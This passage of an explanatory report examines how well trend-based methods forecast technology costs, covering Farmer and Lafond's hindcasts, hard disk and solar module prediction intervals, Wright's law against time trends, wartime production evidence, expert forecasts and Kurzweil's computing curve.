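where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the fraction that carries over. They set θ to 0.63 for all technologies, which gives successive yearly changes a correlation of 0.45. The central forecast stays the same, but over long periods the variance nearly doubles, so the typical error in the logarithm grows by almost 40%.

The value of θ is the least secure part of the method. Farmer and Lafond got an average of only 0.25 when they estimated it from the individual records. They got 0.63 by choosing the value that made the model's predicted errors as large as those they observed. The higher value may therefore also compensate for other defects of the model, such as its failure to allow for occasional changes in a technology's drift. They acknowledge that θ probably varies between technologies and that their records are too short to measure it separately for each.

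### 6,391 forecasts of the past

Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Its compilers had searched the literature and included technologies mainly because someone had published their costs. Farmer and Lafond had 66 records covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant fall in cost.

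The hindcasts used a window of only five yearly changes, or six data points. This is too few for a good forecast, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. With a 20-year record, the forecaster estimates the drift in year 6 and predicts the cost in each of the next 14 years. In year 7 the window moves forward a year and there are 13 costs left to predict, and so on until year 19, when only one is left. That makes 105 forecasts from one record. The 53 records yielded 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

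Because these forecasts overlap heavily, ordinary significance tests would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated cost records with the same lengths, drifts and noise as the real ones, made the same forecasts from them, and repeated this thousands of times to see how much the results varied by chance.

With θ at 0.63, the average squared error grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. It stayed within the simulated range for forecasts of one to 20 years, although it was close to the edge at one year. The individual errors also roughly followed the predicted distribution. Between 16% and 21% of the artificial data sets, depending on the measure of mismatch, fitted that distribution worse than the real data did. A version of the model with no correlation between shocks predicted squared errors about half as large as the real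 ones, and the data clearly ruled it out.

At long range, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was some evidence of it beyond 11 years, but from far fewer technologies.

Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from four yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. Across the whole collection, the benefit of a longer record outweighed the harm done by data from before a structural break, which counts against the common advice to use only recent data.

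A record twice as long yields more than twice as many forecasts, so some technologies supplied far more than others. The cost of milk in the United States, which fell by about 2% a year over a 79-year record, supplied 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while hard disks supplied 105. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally did not qualitatively change the results, so milk alone did not produce the good fit.

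The test has little long-range data, and equal weighting cannot make up for that. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one forecast 20 years ahead. They yield 121 such forecasts, including 54 for milk, 13 for transistors and 12 for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. The 13 transistor forecasts start in successive years, so they cover mostly the same period. The directly relevant evidence for using this method to forecast computing 20 years ahead is therefore little more than the histories of transistors and DRAM.

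### The 13 technologies that did not improve

The 13 excluded records, one in five of the collection, showed no clear improvement. They include crude oil, petrol, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Crude oil had a drift of 0.01, practically zero, while nuclear electricity had a drift of 0.13, so it had been getting more expensive. Farmer and Lafond excluded these records because they wanted to study technologies that were improving. That is reasonable, but it limits what the hindcasts support. If a technology's cost has fallen over its whole record, its past rate of decline is a useful guide to its future rate. The hindcasts do not give the chance that a technology picked at random will get cheaper.

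The exclusion also let some knowledge of the future into the hindcasts, because Farmer and Lafond tested each technology for improvement on its full record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A product that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably fail the test, which would remove the forecasts that had gone most wrong. A forecaster at the ten-year mark would have had no reason to exclude that product. Putting such records back would probably strengthen the tendency for progress to fall short of the forecast.

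Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53. The errors grew in much the same way. This is good evidence that no single record drives the results, but it does not show what would happen if the 13 excluded technologies were included.

The database has other gaps. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which excludes products that failed early, and they remark that production rarely fell much in the technologies they had. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of raw materials for many of these products. Longer records might have included a structural break common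 to much of the collection.

Some flaws in the data may instead make the method look less accurate than it could be. A price per television set ignores improvements in the sets, and a price per unit of electricity ignores the cost of making power stations cleaner and safer. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units would make forecasts more accurate, and they regard their results as a lower bound on the achievable accuracy. Expert opinion is a respectable alternative to the method, but its record is not always good. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

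### A prediction interval for disks

Hard disks, one of the 53 technologies, have a record of 20 yearly points, which gives 19 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.58 and a K of 0.32. The central forecast for the change in log price over ten years is −5.8. Since exp(5.8) is about 330, this means the price of storage would fall by a factor of about 330.

With correlated shocks, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

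K·√(A* / (1 + θ²)), where A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

For m = 19 and τ = 10, the last bracket is 15.3 and A* is 38.3. Dividing A* by 1 + θ² = 1.40 gives 27.4. Its square root, 5.23, multiplied by 0.32 gives a standard deviation of 1.68. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast, from 2.5 to 9.1 in the logarithm, so storage should become between 12 and about 9,000 times cheaper. (Student's distribution would widen this slightly, to between 10 and 11,000 times.) Without the correction for correlated shocks, the interval would run from 29 to 3,800 times.

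| Years ahead | Central forecast: times cheaper | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| 5 | 18 | 2.3 to 140 |
| 10 | 330 | 12 to 9,000 |
| 20 | 109,000 | 470 to 25 million |

The interval would be wide but usable for a buyer planning a storage system five years ahead. At 20 years, the top of the interval is more than 50,000 times the bottom, which makes it nearly useless for forecasting a capability that depends on the exact price. The direction of the price change is much easier to predict than its size. According to the model, the chance that disks would be more expensive after ten years was well below 1%.

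Whether the ten-year interval contained the actual price depends on when the forecast began. Farmer and Lafond's table gives the length of the disk record but not its dates. The database was in use by 2013, so the record probably ends no later than 2012, but it could end before or after the break around 2010.

A forecast starting in 2000 succeeds. Smith's price fell from $10 a gigabyte that year to 10 cents in 2010, a factor of 100. For a forecast starting in 2004, the result is closer to borderline. The price fell from $1 a gigabyte to around 4.5 cents at the start of 2015 (judging by what Backblaze paid), a factor of 22.

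A forecast from 2010 fails. Smith's prices for 1990 and 2010 give a drift of −0.58, the same as Farmer and Lafond's, so almost the same interval applies. Even the smallest fall in that interval would have taken the price from ten cents a gigabyte to about 0.8 cents by 2020. Backblaze was paying 1.44 cents in November 2022, a sevenfold fall in nearly 13 years. The cheap drive on sale in November 2025 cost just under one cent a gigabyte, so a fall that was almost certain within ten years under the model had not happened after 15.

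A 95% interval should miss one time in 20, so two or three misses among 53 technologies would be normal. This miss was more extreme, because the model gave less than a 1% chance of a fall as small as sevenfold over nearly 13 years. An unlucky run of yearly shocks is a poor explanation, given what engineers know about the limits disk makers had reached. The drift changed, and the model can represent that only as a series of shocks in the same direction.

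Farmer and Lafond knew that some of their records contained structural breaks. They did not model the breaks, but their hindcast errors include the effects, and they concluded that breaks are not so large or so common as to make forecasting impossible. That conclusion is sound for the collection as a whole but less reassuring for the fastest-improving technologies, where a break causes larger forecast errors.

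Suppose a chemical's cost has been falling with a drift of −0.07 and a K of 0.07, estimated from 15 years of data. If progress stops completely, the cost after ten years will be roughly twice the central forecast, which is still inside the 95% interval. Disks, by contrast, kept improving after 2010 at about a quarter of their former drift, but still ended up outside their 95% interval. Most of the technologies in the test improve slowly, so many of them could have stalled for a decade without their forecasts clearly failing.

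### How typical disks are

Faster technologies are also noisier. Farmer and Lafond found that K rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement:

K = 0.02 + 0.76·|μ|

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in K between technologies. The researchers knew of no reason to expect such a relation, but suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology face a trade-off between risk and return. Applying the same ten-year calculation to five of their records shows how this relation affects forecasts.

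| Technology | Drift μ | Noise K | Times cheaper after 10 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 0.75 to 4.4 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90 | 2.5 to 3,200 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 150 | 16 to 1,400 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330 | 12 to 9,000 |

Forecasters can predict the price of milk to within about 20% ten years ahead, but milk has little effect on future capabilities. The technologies expected to improve the most have the widest forecast intervals. Polystyrene falls between the two, and its expected improvement is small enough that it has about a one in ten chance of being more expensive after ten years.

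Only DNA sequencing improved faster than disks in this collection. These two, along with transistors, DRAM and laser diodes, had drifts between about −0.36 and −0.84, and no other technology had a drift much beyond −0.1. The median was about −0.07, which halves the cost in ten years. A forecaster who assumed disks were typical would have expected a 330-fold improvement over the same period.

Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in all sorts of products, including beer and chemicals, though usually at a much lower rate than in computing. They partly disagree with Bill Gates's remark that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", because he thought exponential improvement was rare. In the four-step argument, the claim that a product stands for technology more widely may therefore be right about the shape of the trend but wrong about its speed, which determines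 when a capability arrives.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a similar pattern using different measurements. The engineer Christopher Magee and his co-workers tracked technical performance as well as cost, in studies including Magee, Basnet and colleagues' *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014). *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) puts the measured rates of improvement between 3% and 65% a year, so doubling times range from 23 years to little more than one. MIT News lists optical and wireless communications, 3D printing and magnetic resonance imaging among the fastest of 28 technologies, and batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines among the slower ones. Some technologies outside computer hardware therefore also improve quickly, though most of these examples still involve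 handling information.

Basnet and Magee propose an explanation for why the rates differ. Inventors everywhere combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. Products vary in how easily they can absorb these ideas. When a machine's parts interact strongly, changing one part upsets several others, and engineers spend much of their effort repairing the side effects. Basnet and Magee draw here on Daniel Whitney, who argued that devices for carrying power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips for processing information. Power-carrying parts have to match one another, produce waste heat, and often perform several functions at once to keep the machine a reasonable size. Performance also depends on physical dimensions according to laws that differ from one technology to another, so the same design change improves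 some products much more than others.

If this theory is right, the gap between computing and most other technologies has lasting physical causes, and slower fields will not automatically catch up by imitating faster ones. The theory agrees with several known facts, but Basnet and Magee call for independent tests of its other predictions.

Disk storage per dollar has since grown more slowly, by about 16% a year between 2009 and 2022. That rate is ordinary among the patent-based estimates for 1,757 technologies, most of which are below 25% a year. These estimates are weakest where direct measurements are missing, and some of those gaps matter a great deal for forecasting capability. Anuraag Singh, who led the study that produced the estimates, told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured long-run improvement in some large fields, including software and clinical medicine.

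### Later work on the method

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of such models developed at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. On its project page on technological forecasting, the institute says that rates of progress in many technologies persist enough to be useful for forecasting. The 13 exclusions and the disks are reasons to say "many" rather than "all". Tsai and colleagues describe this model as one of several in use, and report a comparison of forecasting models in which all gave acceptable results and none was best on every data set.

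The most recent extension, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), applies tested error ranges to the spread of a technology rather than its cost. It uses S-curves, in which growth eventually levels off. Its 90% interval for the world's wind power in 2050 runs from 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), and its interval for solar power is several times wider. Even with an explicit ceiling on growth, the top of the wind interval is about four times the bottom for a forecast of about 25 years.

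INET Oxford now also applies this approach to artificial intelligence. Farmer leads a team that is collecting data on how quickly people adopt AI tools and how the tools' abilities improve, and they plan to publish the results through Our World in Data. With long, consistent records of what a technology can do, forecasters could test predictions of capability directly, as Farmer and Lafond tested predictions of cost.

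## Solar modules: does cost follow time or production?

Forecasting a product's cost by extending its trend over time assumes that the product gets cheaper each year, however much of it people make. People who think cost depends on production instead usually cite solar modules. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of 2,330 after inflation. Over the same period, the industry grew from its first practical product, which powered a satellite in 1958, to supplying power stations. Supporters of solar subsidies argue that this growth made modules cheaper, so paying for more growth would make them cheaper still.

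The idea goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories in 1936 and found that an aeroplane cost less to build the more of them a factory had already built. Wright's law is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

cost = a·x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how strongly cost responds to production. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the fall per doubling, often called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the fall is 20%, roughly what Wright found for aircraft. The second unit costs 20% less than the first, and the 2,000th costs 20% less than the 1,000th. Since each doubling takes more units than the last, the cost falls at a steady yearly rate only if yearly production keeps growing.

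The usual explanation of Wright's law is that workers and managers get better at a job with practice. Research spending also tends to rise and machinery to improve as a product's sales grow, and cumulative production is a proxy for all of these.

### When the two laws give the same line

The rival hypothesis, the generalised Moore's law, is that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out that the two laws agree whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose it grows at a logarithmic rate r, so that x = x(0)·exp(rt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

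cost = a·x(0)^(−b)·exp(−brt)

which is an exponential trend with drift μ = −br.

If a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production grows 40% a year, then b is 0.322 and r is ln 1.4, or 0.336, so the drift is −0.108 and the cost falls about 10% a year. Cost plotted against time on a logarithmic axis would form a straight line, and a reader could not tell from the chart whether time or production was responsible. But if growth in cumulative production slowed to 10% a year, the cost would fall only 3% a year under Wright's law.

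Nagy and colleagues compared the laws by hindcasting their 62 cost records. Wright's law did best, with the time trend close behind. The time trend's errors grew slightly faster with the length of the forecast, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between laws. In almost every record, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured b was close to the value Sahal's formula gives.

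Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 products, using the random-walk method that Farmer and Lafond had used for time trends. The Wright's law forecasts had a large advantage because they used actual future cumulative production, which a real forecaster would not know, yet they were only slightly more accurate than the time-trend forecasts. Errors from the two methods were usually in the same direction and similar in size.

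One reason is that cumulative production grows smoothly, since a bad year for sales barely changes the total ever made. Lafond and colleagues showed that if production grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.1 a year with random fluctuations, the fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are less than a quarter as large. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly steady rate over time.

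In their estimates for six products, the choice of law has little effect on the fit. Noise (K) is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, estimated under each law.

| Product | Growth of cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling | Noise, time trend | Noise, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 0.240 | 0.226 |
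| DRAM | 89% | 38% | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 84% | 47% | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Milk | 0.7% | 83% | 0.023 | 0.023 |

For solar modules, the two laws imply almost identical drifts, −0.1209 and −0.1213. Wright's law fits transistors a little better and disks a little worse. The figure for milk is absurd as a measure of learning. Cumulative milk production takes about a century to double, so the formula attributes to a single doubling everything dairy farming has gained from a century of progress in other fields.

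Other research is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 test by Alberth in which cost followed production much more closely than time. They also cite work by Magee and co-workers on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, had not grown exponentially.

### Subsidies and slowing markets

If production keeps growing at its old rate, a forecaster can use the time trend without forecasting production. The choice between the time trend and the production trend matters when someone deliberately changes the rate of production or when the market slows on its own.

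Suppose a subsidy makes cumulative production of solar modules twice what it would otherwise have been. If production causes the fall in cost, modules become 23% cheaper for every buyer worldwide, including those who never paid for the subsidy. If cost depends only on time, the subsidy doesn't affect it, and the government would have done better to wait and buy the same modules later for less. Way et al. (2022) forecast energy costs under three scenarios and concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels. The case for moving quickly is much stronger if building more equipment makes it cheaper. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but causation is not.

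The solar market is now slowing. The world's solar capacity passed 3,000 gigawatts early in 2026, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects installations of 547 gigawatts in 2026, rising to 632 gigawatts in 2030. That would roughly double total capacity in five years, whereas the 37% yearly growth in the table would increase it almost fivefold.

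Installed capacity is close to cumulative production because few panels have been retired yet. With one doubling of capacity in five years, Wright's law implies that modules will become 23% cheaper by the end of 2030, while the time trend implies 45%. A forecaster who extends the price trend without considering sales is therefore using the more optimistic of the two, perhaps unknowingly.

Wright's law also doesn't specify whose production to count. A factory's costs may fall with its own output, its country's or the whole world's, and production of an old variant of a product may or may not count towards a new one. *The structure of technological learning* compares these options for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Defensible choices gave materially different cost forecasts, even with the same fall in cost per doubling of production.

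### Nordhaus's objection

In 2014 the economist William Nordhaus argued that the usual way of measuring learning rates exaggerates them. Costs fall partly because of progress that would have happened anyway, such as better materials from other industries. Lower prices then attract more buyers, so production rises. Someone who plots cost against cumulative production credits production with the whole fall in cost, even though falling costs caused some of the rise in production.

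Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's model in two equations. With slightly different letters, they are

cost = c₀·x^(−b)·exp(−ht)

production = D₀·cost^(−ε)·exp(dt)

Here b is the true effect of experience and h is the yearly progress that would have come anyway. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unconnected with price, and ε is its elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If production grows exponentially, an analyst who fits Wright's law will not measure b but

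β = (h + b·d) / (d + ε·h)

The two are equal if h is zero. Otherwise β mixes learning with background progress and the behaviour of buyers.

A model with no learning can reproduce the solar record. In this model, b is zero and costs fall with a drift of −0.121 for outside reasons. Demand grows at 0.197 a year by itself and has an elasticity of 1, so falling prices add another 0.121. Production then grows at 0.318 a year, as it did, and β is 0.121/0.318, or 0.38. Cost therefore falls 23% per doubling, matching the table, even though a subsidy would not lower the cost here. These values are invented. They show only that the cost and production records can't by themselves rule out the possibility that solar learning is an illusion.

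Including both time and production in a regression rarely separates their effects, because the two variables rise together. When Nordhaus tried it, some estimates of the learning effect changed more than tenfold. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with a law that combined the two variables. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they left it out of their final comparison.

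### Evidence from the Second World War

To separate the two causes, researchers need a period when something other than price drove production and production did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War. The government ordered what its commanders needed, and an official review board wrote in 1943 that in running a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production no longer rose in step with time.

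For example, Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 vehicles a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. If cost had depended on the current scale of production, it should have risen again when output fell.

The researchers assembled three datasets. The first gave monthly labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, and came partly from Ford's archives. The second paired an early and a late unit cost for hundreds of products, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contained price indices for military contracts. They then estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a time trend common to all products.

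| Data | Number of series or products | Average fall in cost per month | Fall per doubling, allowing for the time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 | 6.4% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Nordhaus was therefore right that simple learning curves overstate the effect of production, but some effect remained after the researchers allowed for time. The estimated fall in unit cost with each doubling of experience was about 7% when they considered experience alone and 4% when they also included time.

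The labour data are the strongest evidence, and most of them concern aircraft. For contract prices, the effect of experience was not statistically significant once the time trend was included, and it disappeared when each branch of the military had its own time trend. The researchers also had to estimate how much of each product American factories had made before the war. Under other plausible assumptions, the share due to time could rise to about 70%.

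The time trend also probably includes more than progress that would have come anyway. In the labour data it is more than 2% a month, far faster than ordinary economic progress. Some of it may reflect new machinery, which the government and manufacturers bought because of the war. If so, the demand for weapons lowered costs by more than the experience figure suggests, though the extra reduction came from machinery rather than from workers learning their jobs.

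Ilzetzki found that surging wartime orders raised productivity in aircraft plants, mainly in those already short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, sent work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. But *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. The two findings can both be true if factories lost a lot of productivity when they switched suddenly to unfamiliar products, then regained some of it as they learned to make them. A subsidy for solar modules need not cause that initial loss, because it expands an existing industry.

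If the half-and-half split held for solar modules, and total capacity doubled in the next five years, modules would become about 35% cheaper, compared with 23% under Wright's law and 45% under the time trend. However, nobody has measured the split for solar. Solar manufacturers have also changed their designs repeatedly, while the wartime goods mostly kept a fixed design.

### The 2013 price forecast and what followed

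Farmer and Lafond used solar modules to demonstrate their forecasting method. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and estimated a drift of −0.10 and a noise K of 0.15 from 33 yearly price changes. Their central forecast was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, to about $0.15 a watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars. They gave about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

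The same formula gives a central forecast of $0.22 for 2026, with a 95% interval from $0.04 to $1.21. The interval is wide partly because solar prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K.

On 17 November 2026 the benchmark export price for mainstream Chinese modules was $0.106 a watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). With inflation of about 2.7% a year since 2013, that is roughly $0.075 in 2013 dollars. The price was well inside the interval but a third of the central forecast, which would not have reached that level until about 2037. Under the model, a price this low had about a one in ten chance. Modules had become 17% cheaper a year on average, compared with 10% in the central forecast.

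The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different series. The recent one excludes shipping and import tariffs, which many buyers pay. It is also unusually low relative to the cost of production. Shanghai Metals Market's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) describes Chinese factories with ample output and large stocks selling at close to cash cost, where the price barely covers running expenses. Some of the fall in price since 2013 therefore came from lower profits. But even if a sustainable price were 50% higher, it would be only half the central forecast.

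The outcome Farmer and Lafond thought 5% likely is now almost impossible, since the inflation-adjusted price would have to rise elevenfold in four years. This is weak support for their method, because anyone who expected cheaper panels would have passed the same test. The price's position within the interval is more informative, and one price at the tenth percentile is no reason to reject the model.

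Wright's law would not obviously have done better either. The solar fleet tripled in the four years to early 2026, growing 32% a year. That is slower than the 37% in Lafond and colleagues' record, so Wright's law would have implied a slightly slower fall in price over those years than the time trend did. Modules became cheaper than either law implied, either because something besides production volume lowered prices or because prices responded more strongly to production than in the past.

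Recent prices have not followed either law. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) quotes a Chinese manufacturer who said modules cost around 0.70 yuan a watt at the end of 2024. In October 2026, modules for large solar farms in China again cost 0.70 yuan a watt. In between, prices fell, then jumped when silver became expensive and China withdrew a tax rebate on exports. Under the time trend, prices would have fallen about 21% over the two years. An error of this size is about one standard deviation for a two-year forecast, so it's too early to say the trend has broken.

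### Experts against trend lines

Experts might forecast costs better than a trend line because they also know about silver prices, factory plans and new cell designs. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took ranges that experts had given in past surveys, made forecasts from the same period with four statistical models based on either time or production, and compared both with the costs observed in 2019.

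The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, the institute of one of the researchers, the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods' central forecasts were too high for five of the six. The sample is small, with six related technologies over at most ten years, during a period of strong government support. The researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better.

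The experts' main fault was overconfidence, which *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes as common in technology forecasts. Their caution about falling prices may have a social cause. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz (*Is solar power getting cheaper*) that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% price fall within ten years, even though solar has already had one. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

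Experts seem to do better when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and co-workers asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised, then took a learning rate from existing technologies with similar ratings. In a check against past costs of solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs.

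The IEA's outlooks for solar deployment are a much longer record of expert judgement. The researcher Auke Hoekstra charted them against actual installations, and Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern. Each outlook started from the latest figure for yearly installations, which was higher than the last outlook's, and kept it about level. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) traces the errors back to 2002. The agency's main scenario in 2015 kept additions of all renewable power at 144 gigawatts a year until 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). In 2025 the world installed 634 gigawatts of solar alone, by the agency's count.

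In the agency's defence, its scenarios show the effects of stated policies and are not quite predictions. A later review of its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The problem was specific to solar, a small technology growing very fast. Like S-curves fitted to early data, the solar projections repeatedly placed the point where growth starts to slow close to the date of the projection.

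Installations did fall in 2026, for the first time in over a decade. The IEA estimates 547 gigawatts for the year, 14% less than in 2025. The agency had expected a slight slowdown, as pv magazine reported in October 2025, so this time its caution was justified and, if anything, insufficient. The research company BloombergNEF had been more optimistic. Early in 2025 it expected 753 gigawatts for 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), but by the end of November 2026 it had cut its forecast to 556.

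Module prices had little to do with the downturn. Øvrebø attributes it mainly to a 2025 rule change in China that requires solar and wind producers to sell their electricity on the open market, where they get much lower prices than before. BloombergNEF also sees several large markets approaching saturation, with more hours in which operators must switch panels off to avoid overloading the grid. In those places, the grid and the market for midday electricity now limit growth, and cheaper modules do little to change that.

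## Computing per dollar and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Disk makers ran into physical limits on magnetic grains, and solar companies are running into crowded grids. To get around such limits, Ray Kurzweil follows a task instead of a product, so that when one technology stalls, another can continue the trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) did this for calculation by plotting how many instructions per second an inflation-adjusted $1,000 would buy on 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.

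### One curve through five kinds of machine

The series starts with the machines that processed the 1890 US census and continues through computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, the only stage that Moore's law covers. Kurzweil calls each of these five stages a paradigm, meaning a method that brings exponential growth until its potential runs out.

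On a logarithmic axis, his points curve upwards. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2000. With C for calculations per second per $1,000, his fitted formula is

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The yearly rise in the logarithm itself grows exponentially, by a factor of 3.4 a century. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

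| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, by the formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil was still describing this pace eight years later. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the IBM mainframe he had shared as a student. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months.

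Kurzweil attributes the trend to engineers using today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his model, the percentage growth of computing per dollar is proportional to spending on computing. Constant spending produces an ordinary exponential trend, and exponentially growing spending produces a double exponential. But the model reproduces the fitted curve only if spending grows by 1.2% a year, or a factor of 3.4 a century. Actual spending on computers started from almost nothing and grew far faster. It is safer to treat the curve as a description of 49 data points than as a consequence of the theory.

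### From calculators to machine intelligence

The essay contains all four steps of the argument from a product's trend to future capability. The curve shows the past exponential growth. Kurzweil concedes that every paradigm follows an S-curve, but he argues that growth will continue because another paradigm takes over when one nears its limit, and the successive S-curves join into a continuing exponential. One paradigm had already replaced another four times. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips.

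To show that computing is representative of technology more widely, Kurzweil also charted other trends, including computer memory, magnetic storage, DNA sequencing, data transmission and the number of computers on the internet. Magnetic storage is important to his case because progress in disks depends little on shrinking transistors, so it is partly independent evidence. The chart of magnetic storage per dollar in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* drew partly on the price lists of Ivan Smith and John McCallum.

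Kurzweil is most careful about the last step, from cheap computing to intelligence. He calls sufficient hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He says the software could come from training neural networks or, more promisingly, from scanning the human brain and copying its design. He expects brain scanners to be good enough in time because they too are improving exponentially. His claim about capability therefore depends on other technologies keeping pace with computing.

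The claim about successors is weaker than it looks on the chart, because it rests on only four successions, all from a list of machines that became famous. The argument also gives no way to predict when a successor will arrive. Heat-assisted recording, the successor in disks, arrived about 16 years late, long after storage per dollar had left its old trend line. Three-dimensional circuits are common in flash memory, where manufacturers stack the cells vertically, but processors still consist mainly of flat silicon.

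Kurzweil also predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the second decade of the century. Language models did this convincingly in the early 2020s, only a little late, even though one of the trends supporting his prediction had failed. Their developers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, one of the routes he had mentioned, and did not need his favoured route of scanning a brain.

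### Functional metrics

Kurzweil's curve makes sense only if a calculation means the same thing for every machine on it. Tuomi points out that an instruction may handle one bit or a thousand. Instructions per second therefore measure different amounts of work on different machines. The number of clock cycles per instruction has also changed. The processor in the original IBM PC took about 12, while chips of the early 2000s could complete three or more instructions in a single cycle.

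From 2000 on, Kurzweil changes the unit and bases his figures on the simple calculations that a neural network performs at its connections, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this change allows computing to reach the levels on the later part of the curve about six years sooner.

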